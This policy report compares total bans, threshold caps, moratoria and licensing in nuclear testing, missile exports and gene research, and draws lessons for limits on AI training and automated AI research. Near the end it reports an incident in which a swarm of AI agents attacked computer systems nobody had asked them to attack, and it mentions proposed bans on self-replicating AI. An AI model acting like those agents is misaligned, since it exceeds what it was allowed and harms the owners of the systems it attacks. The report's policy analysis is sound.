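# Threshold Bans and Comprehensive Bans: What Nuclear Testing, Missile Controls and Biotechnology Suggest for Limits on AI

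## The kinds of limit and what it means for one to hold up

Governments have four legal tools for restraining dangerous technologies. They can ban an activity outright, ban it only above some size, halt it for a time, or allow it case by case after review. Anyone drafting a limit on AI systems that help build their successors has to choose among the same four. Each has been tried in nuclear testing, missile exports or biology, under rules that date as far back as 1963 and differ a good deal in how long they lasted and what they achieved.

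### Four forms of limit

- An absolute limit, or comprehensive ban, forbids an activity at any scale. Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reprints, commits each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".
- A threshold ban forbids an activity only above a stated quantity. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test no weapon larger than 150 kilotons.
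- A moratorium is a temporary halt that ends on a date or when stated conditions are in place. In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until it had adopted a new policy on them.
- A review framework lets risky work go ahead if a designated body approves it. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the 2014 halt with a department-level review before any funding decision.

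A graduated limit is any rule that gets stricter as scale or risk increases. Threshold bans, tiers of oversight and case-by-case review are all examples. A conditional pathway is a published list of requirements that, once met, would allow a use that is now off limits. Licensing is another name for a review framework. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) mentions it as an option for AI companies, on the model of nuclear energy.

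Real rules mix the forms. The 1963 test ban prohibited all nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but set no limit on the size of underground tests. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for one category of experiment and allows a neighbouring category once an independent panel confirms the project falls outside the first. Even the barred category requires judgement, because it covers only work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote adds that reviewers should weigh those consequences against any contribution to medical countermeasures. A ban with no permitted amount still has to define what it bans, and much of the argument can shift to that definition.

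### What the rules restrict

A nuclear test is an explosion that a government sets off to find out whether a weapon design works, how much energy it releases (its yield) and what it does to its surroundings. Designers who cannot test have to rely on old designs, calculation and experiments that stop short of an explosion, so a test ban mainly slows the development of new kinds of weapon. Yield is measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, so the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons allowed explosions about ten times as large.

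Gain-of-function research alters infectious agents or toxins so that they cause disease more readily, spread more easily or infect new hosts, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. Scientists do it to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. The danger is that an enhanced virus escapes or that somebody copies the method. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that any child born from them can pass on.

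Rule-writers most often base AI limits on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (the words or word fragments it trains on). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would use 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, just under a threshold of 10^24. Compute is an appealing measure because it depends on hardware. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare the advanced chips needed for training with the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. In both cases, the product can't be made without the physical input, and few actors have enough of it.

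Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule limits in place of the harm it is meant to prevent. Missile range is another.

Automated AI research is AI development that AI systems carry out with little or no human direction. For example, a system might propose a change to a training method, write the code, run the experiment and decide what to try next. A programmer who accepts suggestions from a coding assistant is automating less of the work, but there is no natural boundary between the two.

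### Legal force

A treaty fully binds states only after signature, ratification and entry into force. Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026) treats signature as acceptance without legal commitment, although under the general law of treaties a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state later binds itself by ratifying, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The treaty enters into force when enough states, or particular named states, have ratified it, and until then its full obligations bind nobody. The 1996 test ban sets an unusually hard condition, since 44 named states must all ratify. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, reported 178 ratifications. The treaty is still not in force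 because nine of the 44 have not ratified it, including the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

An export-control understanding is looser. Governments agree on a list of sensitive goods and on how cautiously to treat requests for them, and each then decides on its own exports under its own law. The Missile Technology Control Regime works this way, and no court or inspectorate enforces its members' commitments. For the most capable missiles, members apply a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse a request unless there is an exceptional reason to grant it.

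A funding rule applies only to people who want the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. A programme that controls the possession, use and transfer of certain dangerous agents and toxins is a partial exception, but federal policy otherwise mostly leaves privately funded research alone. For those it covers, a funding rule can still carry heavy penalties. Under the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a violator can immediately lose current grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order also has grant recipients agree that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act, so anyone who falsely certifies compliance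 can face a claim for damages. But according to the first footnote of the U.S. Government policy of 2026, stopping the research it covers at every American institution would take further legislation.

A criminal law punishes the person who does the forbidden thing, no matter who paid for it. Its weakness is that a researcher can usually move to a country that has no such law.

### The cases

| Year | Rule | Form | What it does |
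|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Absolute in three environments | Forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Threshold ban | Caps US and Soviet underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons |
| 1987 | Missile Technology Control Regime | Threshold, with presumption of denial | Restricts exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km |
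| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Absolute limit | Forbids all nuclear explosions; not in force |
| 1997 | Oviedo Convention (Council of Europe) | Absolute limit | Forbids interventions that aim to alter the genome of descendants |
| 2003 | Chinese health ministry norms | Absolute limit | Forbid fertility clinics to use gene-altered embryos for reproduction |
| 2014 | US gain-of-function pause | Moratorium | Halts new federal funding for selected virus experiments |
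| 2015 | US budget provision on embryo editing | Absolute limit, renewed yearly | Stops the drug regulator from considering trials of heritable editing |
| 2017 | US National Academies report on genome editing | Conditional pathway (advice only) | Lists criteria for allowing trials of heritable editing |
| 2017 | US health department framework | Review framework | Requires review before funding of enhanced pandemic pathogens |
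| 2020 | International commission on heritable editing | Conditional pathway (advice only) | Sets out requirements for a first clinical use |
| 2021 | Chinese criminal law amendment | Absolute limit | Makes implanting edited embryos a crime in serious cases |
| 2024 | US policy on dual-use and pandemic-pathogen research | Review framework | Merges two earlier oversight systems |
| 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Moratorium | Suspends federally funded dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy is ready |
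| 2026 | US policy on high-risk life sciences research | Absolute limit plus review | Bars federal funding for one category and reviews another |

### Four measures of holding up

A limit can "hold up" in any of four senses, and it can do well in one and badly in another.

In this report, a limit counts as adopted if whoever had the authority put it into effect over the actors whose conduct matters. Diplomats use the word more narrowly, for the vote that settles a treaty's text. In that sense, the UN General Assembly adopted the comprehensive test ban on 10 September 1996, after negotiators in Geneva had failed to reach unanimity, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). The treaty only partly meets the broader definition used here.

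A limit holds up in one sense if it is obeyed, meaning that the actors stay within it as far as anyone can tell. A clean record is weaker evidence of obedience when verification, the means by which one party checks on another, is weak. Actors can also obey a limit before it takes legal effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban is still not in force, yet Peace and Health Blog judges all its signatories to be in compliance. That judgment depends partly on how large an explosion must be to count as a test.

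A limit can hold up by keeping its original level and scope, meaning that the number, the definitions and the list of covered activities do not change. This is the easiest of the four senses to measure, because anyone can check it by comparing the successive texts.

A limit can hold up in the sense that it still prevented the harm it was designed to prevent. This is the reason for having the limit, but it is also the hardest thing to establish, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the limit. Pandemics that start in laboratories are rare with or without a funding pause, so three years without such a pandemic would be weak evidence that a pause worked.

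An invented case shows how a limit can fail on the last measure while meeting the others. Ten factories sit on a lake, and a law allows each to discharge 100 kg of solvent a day. The solvent carries one unit of toxicity per kilogram, so the lake receives at most 1,000 units a day, and its fish can survive 2,000. Some years later the factories switch to a solvent that works in half the quantity but is 20 times as toxic per kilogram. Each factory now discharges 50 kg a day, and the lake receives 10,000 units. Parliament passed the law, the 100 kg figure has not changed and every factory complies, but the toxicity has killed the fish. The law used weight as a proxy for toxicity, and the new solvent changed the relation between the two.

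A limit can change without failing, depending on the direction of the change and the reason for it. In the same story, if the regulator had cut the allowance to 5 kg when the new solvent appeared, the law would have saved the lake, even though the original limit had changed.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The historical cases are few and well known. A limit that worked quietly, or was abandoned during drafting, is much less likely to end up in a history book than one that ended in a scandal or a Senate vote. The cases also differ in far more than form. The 150-kiloton cap and the missile guidelines both rely on thresholds, but the first is a treaty between two governments about their own weapons and the second is a voluntary understanding among many governments about what they sell. If the two fared differently, the threshold may have had little to do with it. Governments also tend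 to settle for a cap or a review when they can't get a ban, so the weaker forms are often used in harder cases, and a simple count of successes would understate how well they work.

Applying these lessons to AI is a further step, and researchers have debated it in a sizeable literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. They cover the early development of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Discussions of institutions most often use the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, as a model. The most common cautionary example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. Test bans are not among the main precedents in this work.

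The standard objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology is that the two are too different. AI is general-purpose software, built mostly by private firms. It is hard to detect and changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Klyman and Piliero add that civil and military nuclear work are fairly clearly separated, whereas the same AI system can help design a drug or a nerve agent. Hatz accepts the differences but replies that most uses of the analogy do not require the technologies to be alike. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of what to avoid. It also makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, because statesmen once took similar ones seriously.

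That defence covers some uses of analogy better than others. Borrowing a concept requires little resemblance between the cases. A warning requires more. If Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to lock in an American lead, the episode is a warning for AI only where a rival would see a new proposal the same way. The argument that a type of limit will last for AI because it lasted for nuclear tests requires the most resemblance, and Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly calls for close similarity. Historians covered in the review also caution that history can't be rerun with one thing changed and that the nuclear age happened only once.

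A more defensible approach is to identify what made a rule last or fail and then check whether AI shares that feature. Ease of detection is an obvious candidate. A large underground explosion registers on seismometers in other countries, but a training run sends out no comparable signal, and anyone who holds a finished model can copy it. Baker, in a work Hatz reviews, argues that checks on chips could still reduce the problem to a level of difficulty that nuclear inspectors have handled before. AI looks more like biology in its ownership. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. They suggest holding developers of dangerous systems to standards like those for gain-of-function work on lethal pathogens.

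## The case for absolute limits

Two enemies may both prefer a restrained war to an unrestrained one but be unable to negotiate the restraints. Thomas Schelling (1980), an American economist, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that such enemies can still settle on lines that stand out, and that "none" usually stands out in a way that "some" does not. Most later arguments for total bans use this reasoning, including arguments about peacetime treaties, which Schelling had less in mind.

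### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

Suppose two people must divide $100 without talking, and each gets what they claim only if the claims total no more than $100. Schelling argues that they can succeed by each claiming half. An even split may also be fair, but it works because each person expects the other to expect it. Schelling calls such a solution a focal point. Two commanders who cannot communicate might stop at a river for the same reason.

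Schelling applies this to poison gas, which the main European powers did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have settled on a partial rule, such as gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Schelling grants that some of these rules made sense and might have been fairer. But under a rule of "some gas", each side could only have guessed how much the other had in mind, where and in what circumstances, whereas "no gas" left none of these questions open. A failed first attempt might also have ruined the chance of agreeing on any limit.

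If two governments each pick at random from ten equally plausible caps, they match one time in ten. If zero is also an option and both notice that it stands out, they can match every time by choosing it. Schelling proposes a similar exercise in which people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if their limits are identical. He predicts that only simple, qualitative limits would produce many matches. This is a thought experiment, and he does not offer it as proof that such limits last.

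On Schelling's account, a limit gets its authority from the shared expectation that both sides will respect it, and the physical facts matter much less. A small nuclear weapon may do no more damage than a large load of ordinary explosive, yet everybody treats its use as a different kind of act. Nuclear weapons come in a nearly continuous range of sizes, so once one side has used a small one, no particular size or target is an obvious place to stop. Schelling made the point again in *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, he asks, why not eleven? If one bridge is important enough to justify a bomb, somebody will soon find a second target that is almost as important. Each breach makes the next easier to excuse, and because both sides can foresee this,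 they have a reason not to cross the original line.

He also thought that an agreement to suspend nuclear tests, or even a long public discussion of one, would help preserve the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. If so, a test ban could be useful beyond slowing weapon design.

This argument may apply less strongly to written law. Schelling himself says that with enough time and legal resources, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. A treaty can have definitions and annexes, and its drafters don't have to guess what the other side is thinking. Schelling argues that open negotiation also requires expectations to converge, so obvious solutions keep some of their influence. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than his claim about silent bargaining.

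Arbitrary lines can become focal too. The 38th parallel is only a line of latitude, yet Schelling thinks it was a powerful focus for a stalemate in Korea, partly because it was on everybody's map. A numerical cap might also become focal after governments have published it and used it for years, though zero has an advantage at the start.

A focal line helps only parties who want restraint. Schelling describes the understanding against using gas as voluntary and reciprocal, enforceable only by the threat of using gas in return. Even a clear line gives no reason for restraint to a government that expects to gain from crossing it and does not fear the response.

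### Any instance is a breach

A total ban also has the practical advantage that nobody has to measure how much of the activity took place. If a country may keep no shells of some type, a photograph of one proves a violation, whereas a photograph of 50 on a lorry would not if the limit were 1,000. Commanders and laboratory managers can also follow a total ban without calculating whether they are within a limit.

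In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) add that a broader ban can be easier to check than a narrow one. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles, even though the real worry was the nuclear warheads some of them carried, because outsiders could observe a missile much more easily than what was inside it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest treating small armed drones the same way. An autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely piloted one, so states that fear autonomous swarms could ban every small armed drone. The drawback is that states would also give up weapons that nobody was worried about.

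A total ban still depends on how it defines what is banned, and states can exploit gaps in that definition. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas. They did not ban gas released from canisters, and Germany used that loophole early in the First World War. The 1996 nuclear test ban has a similar difficulty with very small explosions.

### Which weapons bans lasted

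Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even with some violations. In their account, success depends on two things:

- Desirability is a weapon's perceived military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", meaning that it is inhumane, indiscriminate or disruptive to the social or political order.
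- Feasibility has four parts: whether states can reach clarity on the degree of restraint they want, whether they are able to comply, whether they can verify that others comply, and how many states have to cooperate for the agreement to succeed.

They think arms control has the best chance when both are high, though even then success is not guaranteed. They consider military value the most important influence on desirability.

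Scharre and Lamberth judge that complete bans on exploding bullets, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions have "largely been successful" because they were clearly defined and covered the weapon entirely. Early twentieth-century rules on submarines and on bombing from the air allowed some uses and forbade others, and they failed when states at war expanded their attacks to the forbidden targets. The rules were also hard to follow. For example, a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship gave up its main protection.

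They suggest in passing that total bans on submarines and military aircraft might have worked better, but this is doubtful on their own theory. Governments that valued submarines enough to break a partial rule would have had the same motive to break a total one, or to refuse to sign it. The medieval ban on crossbows failed for this reason. Popes condemned the weapon's use against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but by the end of the twelfth century it was widely used because it was effective.

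Scharre and Lamberth's main example of a successful ban is the one on blinding lasers, which covers only lasers intended to blind people permanently. Armies give up little by complying, because they may still use "dazzlers", which put an enemy out of action by blinding them temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban's focus on intent also helped, because a rule tied to technical details can go out of date as the technology changes. The case is good evidence for bans that are clear and require governments to give up little, but weaker evidence that a total ban can hold back something governments badly want.

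Successful rules are not always simple. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the landmine and cluster-munition treaties look absolute because their drafters put complicated exceptions into the definitions. The landmine treaty, for example, does not class an anti-vehicle mine as anti-personnel merely because it has a device that explodes when someone tampers with it. A separate article lets members keep a small number of mines for clearance training. Detailed agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also worked, at least for a time, partly because they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime.

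Scharre and Lamberth don't think a general ban on AI is practical, even for armies. "No AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI. Scharre and Lamberth compare such a ban to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, and see more promise in bans on specific military uses.

### Countries can leave a clear ban

The 1997 Ottawa Treaty is a categorical ban on anti-personnel mines. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them, and may not attach reservations to the treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), drawing on the annual Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but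 for years the major holdouts largely avoided using the mines.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). They cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (UN News, 2025). The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026) calls the five withdrawals the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine is also a member, but a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends. Ukraine's government says it has suspended the treaty instead, which Landmine Monitor (2025) considers unlawful.

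The five countries that left the landmine ban were about 3 percent of its members, and 162 remain. But the five were among the members with the strongest reasons to want mines, so their departure matters more in judging the ban than the percentage suggests. Scharre and Lamberth's conditions fit the episode well, although they wrote before it happened and listed landmines among the successes. The perceived military value of mines rose, and Russia was not a member, so its neighbours had no Russian commitment to preserve by keeping their own.

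It is less clear that a softer treaty would have done better. Allowing limited minefields on a threatened border might have kept all five states in the treaty, but it might also have left many of the 55 million mines in storage and done less to stigmatize the weapon. Because the ban was clear, these governments had to announce their decision to leave and wait six months, whereas a vaguer rule might have let them quietly reinterpret their obligations.

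The casualty figures are inconclusive. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But the first withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty took effect only in the last days of 2025, so they can't explain the rise.

### Risks to prohibit and not manage

Some supporters of absolute limits would keep them even if a graduated rule were easier to negotiate. Ordinary risk management asks how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much it would cost to reduce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different principle in the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable. On this view, a government should not permit even limited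 biological warfare in return for good safeguards. The argument is strongest where the harm would be irreversible, because it would then be too late to fix a safeguard that proved too weak.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines applies this principle to AI. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the campaign at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines, which it defines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Its organisers cite the biological, chemical and landmine treaties as precedents. They also argue on practical grounds, much as Schelling did, that rival governments that agree on little else can still agree on a short list of disasters to avoid. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, argued at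 the launch that nations should at least settle what AI must never do (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). In its first six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries, but its account of progress lists no agreement between governments on a set of red lines.

Moral horror has not been enough to produce a ban in the past. Scharre and Lamberth observe that nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, yet their military value has prevented worldwide disarmament. Everybody can also agree that an engineered pandemic is intolerable, but a law can only forbid an experiment or an AI system that makes one somewhat more likely. Almost any work in the field carries some tiny chance of causing one, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. A defender of bans can answer that when nobody can estimate the risk confidently,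 a rule that depends on the estimate is worse than a crude prohibition. This answer has force for AI, where Jackson and colleagues describe the basic scenarios and their probabilities as contested.

The Global Call endorses no specific line, but some of its examples bring back questions of degree. A ban on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons is nearly as simple as "no gas". A proposed ban on mass manipulation, however, sets a threshold, because it applies to systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels". Another would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so the same work could go ahead with approval. Jackson and colleagues find a related weakness in AI companies' limits, where phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon describe the right concern but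 are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

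## The case for graduated limits

A rule that permits some amount of an activity can take three forms, and people often defend one form with reasons that support another. Suppose a government measures AI training runs in units and worries about any run above 100 units.

- A single cap is a threshold ban set at 100. A company planning a run of 90 tells nobody.
- Tiers of oversight keep the prohibition at 100 but add duties below it. A run of 90 might need approval and inspectors on site, while a run of 5 needs nothing.
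- Under case-by-case licensing, a run of 90 or 900 goes ahead if a reviewer accepts the developer's case for it.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found all three ideas in recent proposals for AI treaties. Most of the proposals set a threshold in training compute, but they differ in what happens above it. Some make developers meet safety requirements, others let only a joint international laboratory go further, and a few add a ceiling that nobody may pass. The paper itself recommends a threshold that triggers audits, with government AI safety institutes able to pause a project they find too risky. This is a form of licensing, although the phrase "compute threshold" can make it sound like a cap.

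### Agreeing on part of the problem

Governments can sometimes agree on a partial limit when they can't agree on a total one. The usual evidence is the history of nuclear weapons after 1945, beginning with the Baruch Plan. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes the American report behind the plan, which proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear research, inspect for secret weapons work and license peaceful uses. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in 1946, added sanctions that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only once the system was in place. The Soviet Union responded with a plan for disarmament first and controls afterwards. Both plans aimed to rid the world of nuclear weapons, but to agree on a comprehensive scheme,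 the two governments had to settle who would give up what first.

Governments then dealt with the problem in parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, oversees nuclear materials but does not own them. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. Later treaties covered the spread of nuclear weapons (1968), missile launchers and missile defences (1972), the size of underground tests (1974) and intermediate-range missiles (1987). On this reading, everybody shared the goal of avoiding nuclear war, and each treaty dealt with whatever part of the problem the parties could manage at the time, so a disagreement over one part did not have to delay the others. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI, suggesting that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial,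 targeted measures.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Baruch Plan had problems besides its ambition. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call its failure "overdetermined". Washington and Moscow had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had for international control. A more modest proposal might also have failed that year. Boudreaux, in a work that Hatz reviews, argues that the 1968 treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. If so, the later treaties may have succeeded more because circumstances had changed than because they were less ambitious.

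Several of these "partial" treaties were also complete bans within a narrow scope. The 1963 treaty prohibits all nuclear tests in the environments it covers, and the 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. The record therefore supports starting with a complete ban on a narrow subject at least as well as it supports starting with a limit that allows some activity.

Even supporters of a near-total halt argue that limited steps are easier to agree on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. They accept that governments lack the will to sign it now, so they propose stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building. But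 Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* gives a reason why a total ban might be easier for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its rivals, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its makers too. Governments that believed this would have less reason to insist on a partial limit.

Of the three designs, licensing requires governments to give up the least at the start, because it bans nothing outright. But governments must trust the reviewer, which rival states may find harder than agreeing on a numerical limit.

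### Keeping the benefits

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the planners of the 1940s rejected a simple ban on nuclear technology because the world would have lost its benefits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reasons similarly about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want training to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His company earns its money from the activity he wants to keep legal, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but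 doesn't make it wrong.

A cap preserves the benefits of a technology only if most of them come from systems below it. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they let people keep using existing AI models and allow exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But if the system that could cure diseases is also the dangerous one, a cap blocks the cures too, and only licensing leaves a way to pursue them. The argument from benefits therefore mainly supports licensing. It has little force for a weapon with no peaceful use, such as a blinding laser.

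The permitted activity can also help people do the forbidden one. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries American nuclear knowledge in return for a promise not to build weapons. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received nuclear help for peaceful purposes and later developed a bomb.

### Changing the limit as knowledge grows

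Regulators can raise or lower a numerical threshold without rewriting the rest of the rule, which is useful when nobody knows where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty about AI training and describe the figures in their draft as guesses that need further study. Under their draft, a technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal for governments to meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, and another that recommends revising it as often as every couple of months.

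Anthropic is trying an adjustable limit on itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, contrasts the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if needed.

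Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this misses the point. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not save a driver who can't see the edge. Häggström likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85, and advises stopping the car instead.

Amodei and Häggström disagree about whether there will be enough warning. Regulators can learn from small accidents only if these come before the large one. Amodei thinks the warnings have started. He points to an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he argues that today's models offer plenty of material for studying such failures. He believes that even an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström describes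 a danger that comes without warning, so developers would learn nothing by approaching it more slowly. Nobody can settle this disagreement from the history of other technologies, but whether there will be warning matters more to the choice of limit than the exact length of the wait.

An adjustable limit also needs somebody with the power to adjust it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. If better algorithms make a given amount of computing more dangerous every year, a threshold gets weaker unless the two governments agree to lower it. Tiers have an advantage over a single cap here, because inspectors who watch medium-sized runs can see how fast the technology is changing, and this helps the regulator decide when to change the threshold.

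### Numbers and words

Scher and colleagues claim that numerical caps prevent disputes "that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language". The first of their three precedents is the 1974 cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the warships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. No new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) could exceed 35,000 tons, and each navy had a total allowance (525,000 tons for the United States). The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers.

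Both treaties set limits below what their members already had. The naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships, listed by name, and each superpower had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The 150-kiloton cap, by contrast, restricted future tests and required nobody to give up a weapon. Scher and colleagues need examples of cuts because their proposed ceiling is lower than the computing already used to train some models. They also caution that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

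Even a clear number leaves room for argument. Washington and Moscow argued for years over whether particular tests had exceeded 150 kilotons. Negotiators also have to define what the number measures. The naval treaty had to specify that displacement was measured with the ship fully manned and equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Under START, some bombers counted as carrying one warhead no matter how many bombs they could hold. Scher and colleagues likewise have to say which arithmetic operations count, and that training includes further training of a finished model. Still, negotiators can settle most such questions once, before anyone is accused of a violation, whereas the meaning of a phrase like "meaningful uplift" can be disputed again in every case.

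Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computing as a proxy.

This argument favours a cap over vague wording, but not over a limit of zero, which is just as precise. It also counts against licensing, which relies on a reviewer's judgement. In a tiered system, a number determines who needs approval, but reviewers still use their judgement when granting it.

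### Objections to limits above zero

Critics say that a limit above zero legitimises whatever it allows. Summerscales writes that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty legitimised weapons programmes that had grown out of Atoms for Peace. That fits France, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state, but not India or Pakistan, which never joined. The treaty did give five countries a legal standing that a total ban would have denied them. Scher and colleagues note that it also generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been. Heritable genome editing may offer a more direct test of the criticism, because expert bodies published conditions for a use that many countries prohibited, and a scientist could have read those conditions as permission.

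A cap also gives people a reason to build just under it. The Washington treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, without limiting their number. All five navies soon built ships close to that size. The record is longer for missile exports, where an exporter can avoid the presumption of denial by offering a missile with a range of 290 km when the limit is 300 km.

A limit can still work when people build just under it. A 10,000-ton cruiser, for example, is much less powerful than a battleship. Building under the limit becomes a serious problem when the result can do nearly everything that something above the limit can, or when a buyer can easily upgrade it. Tiers help because someone monitors activity just below the cap. Scher and colleagues would also forbid states to split up groups of AI chips to escape monitoring.

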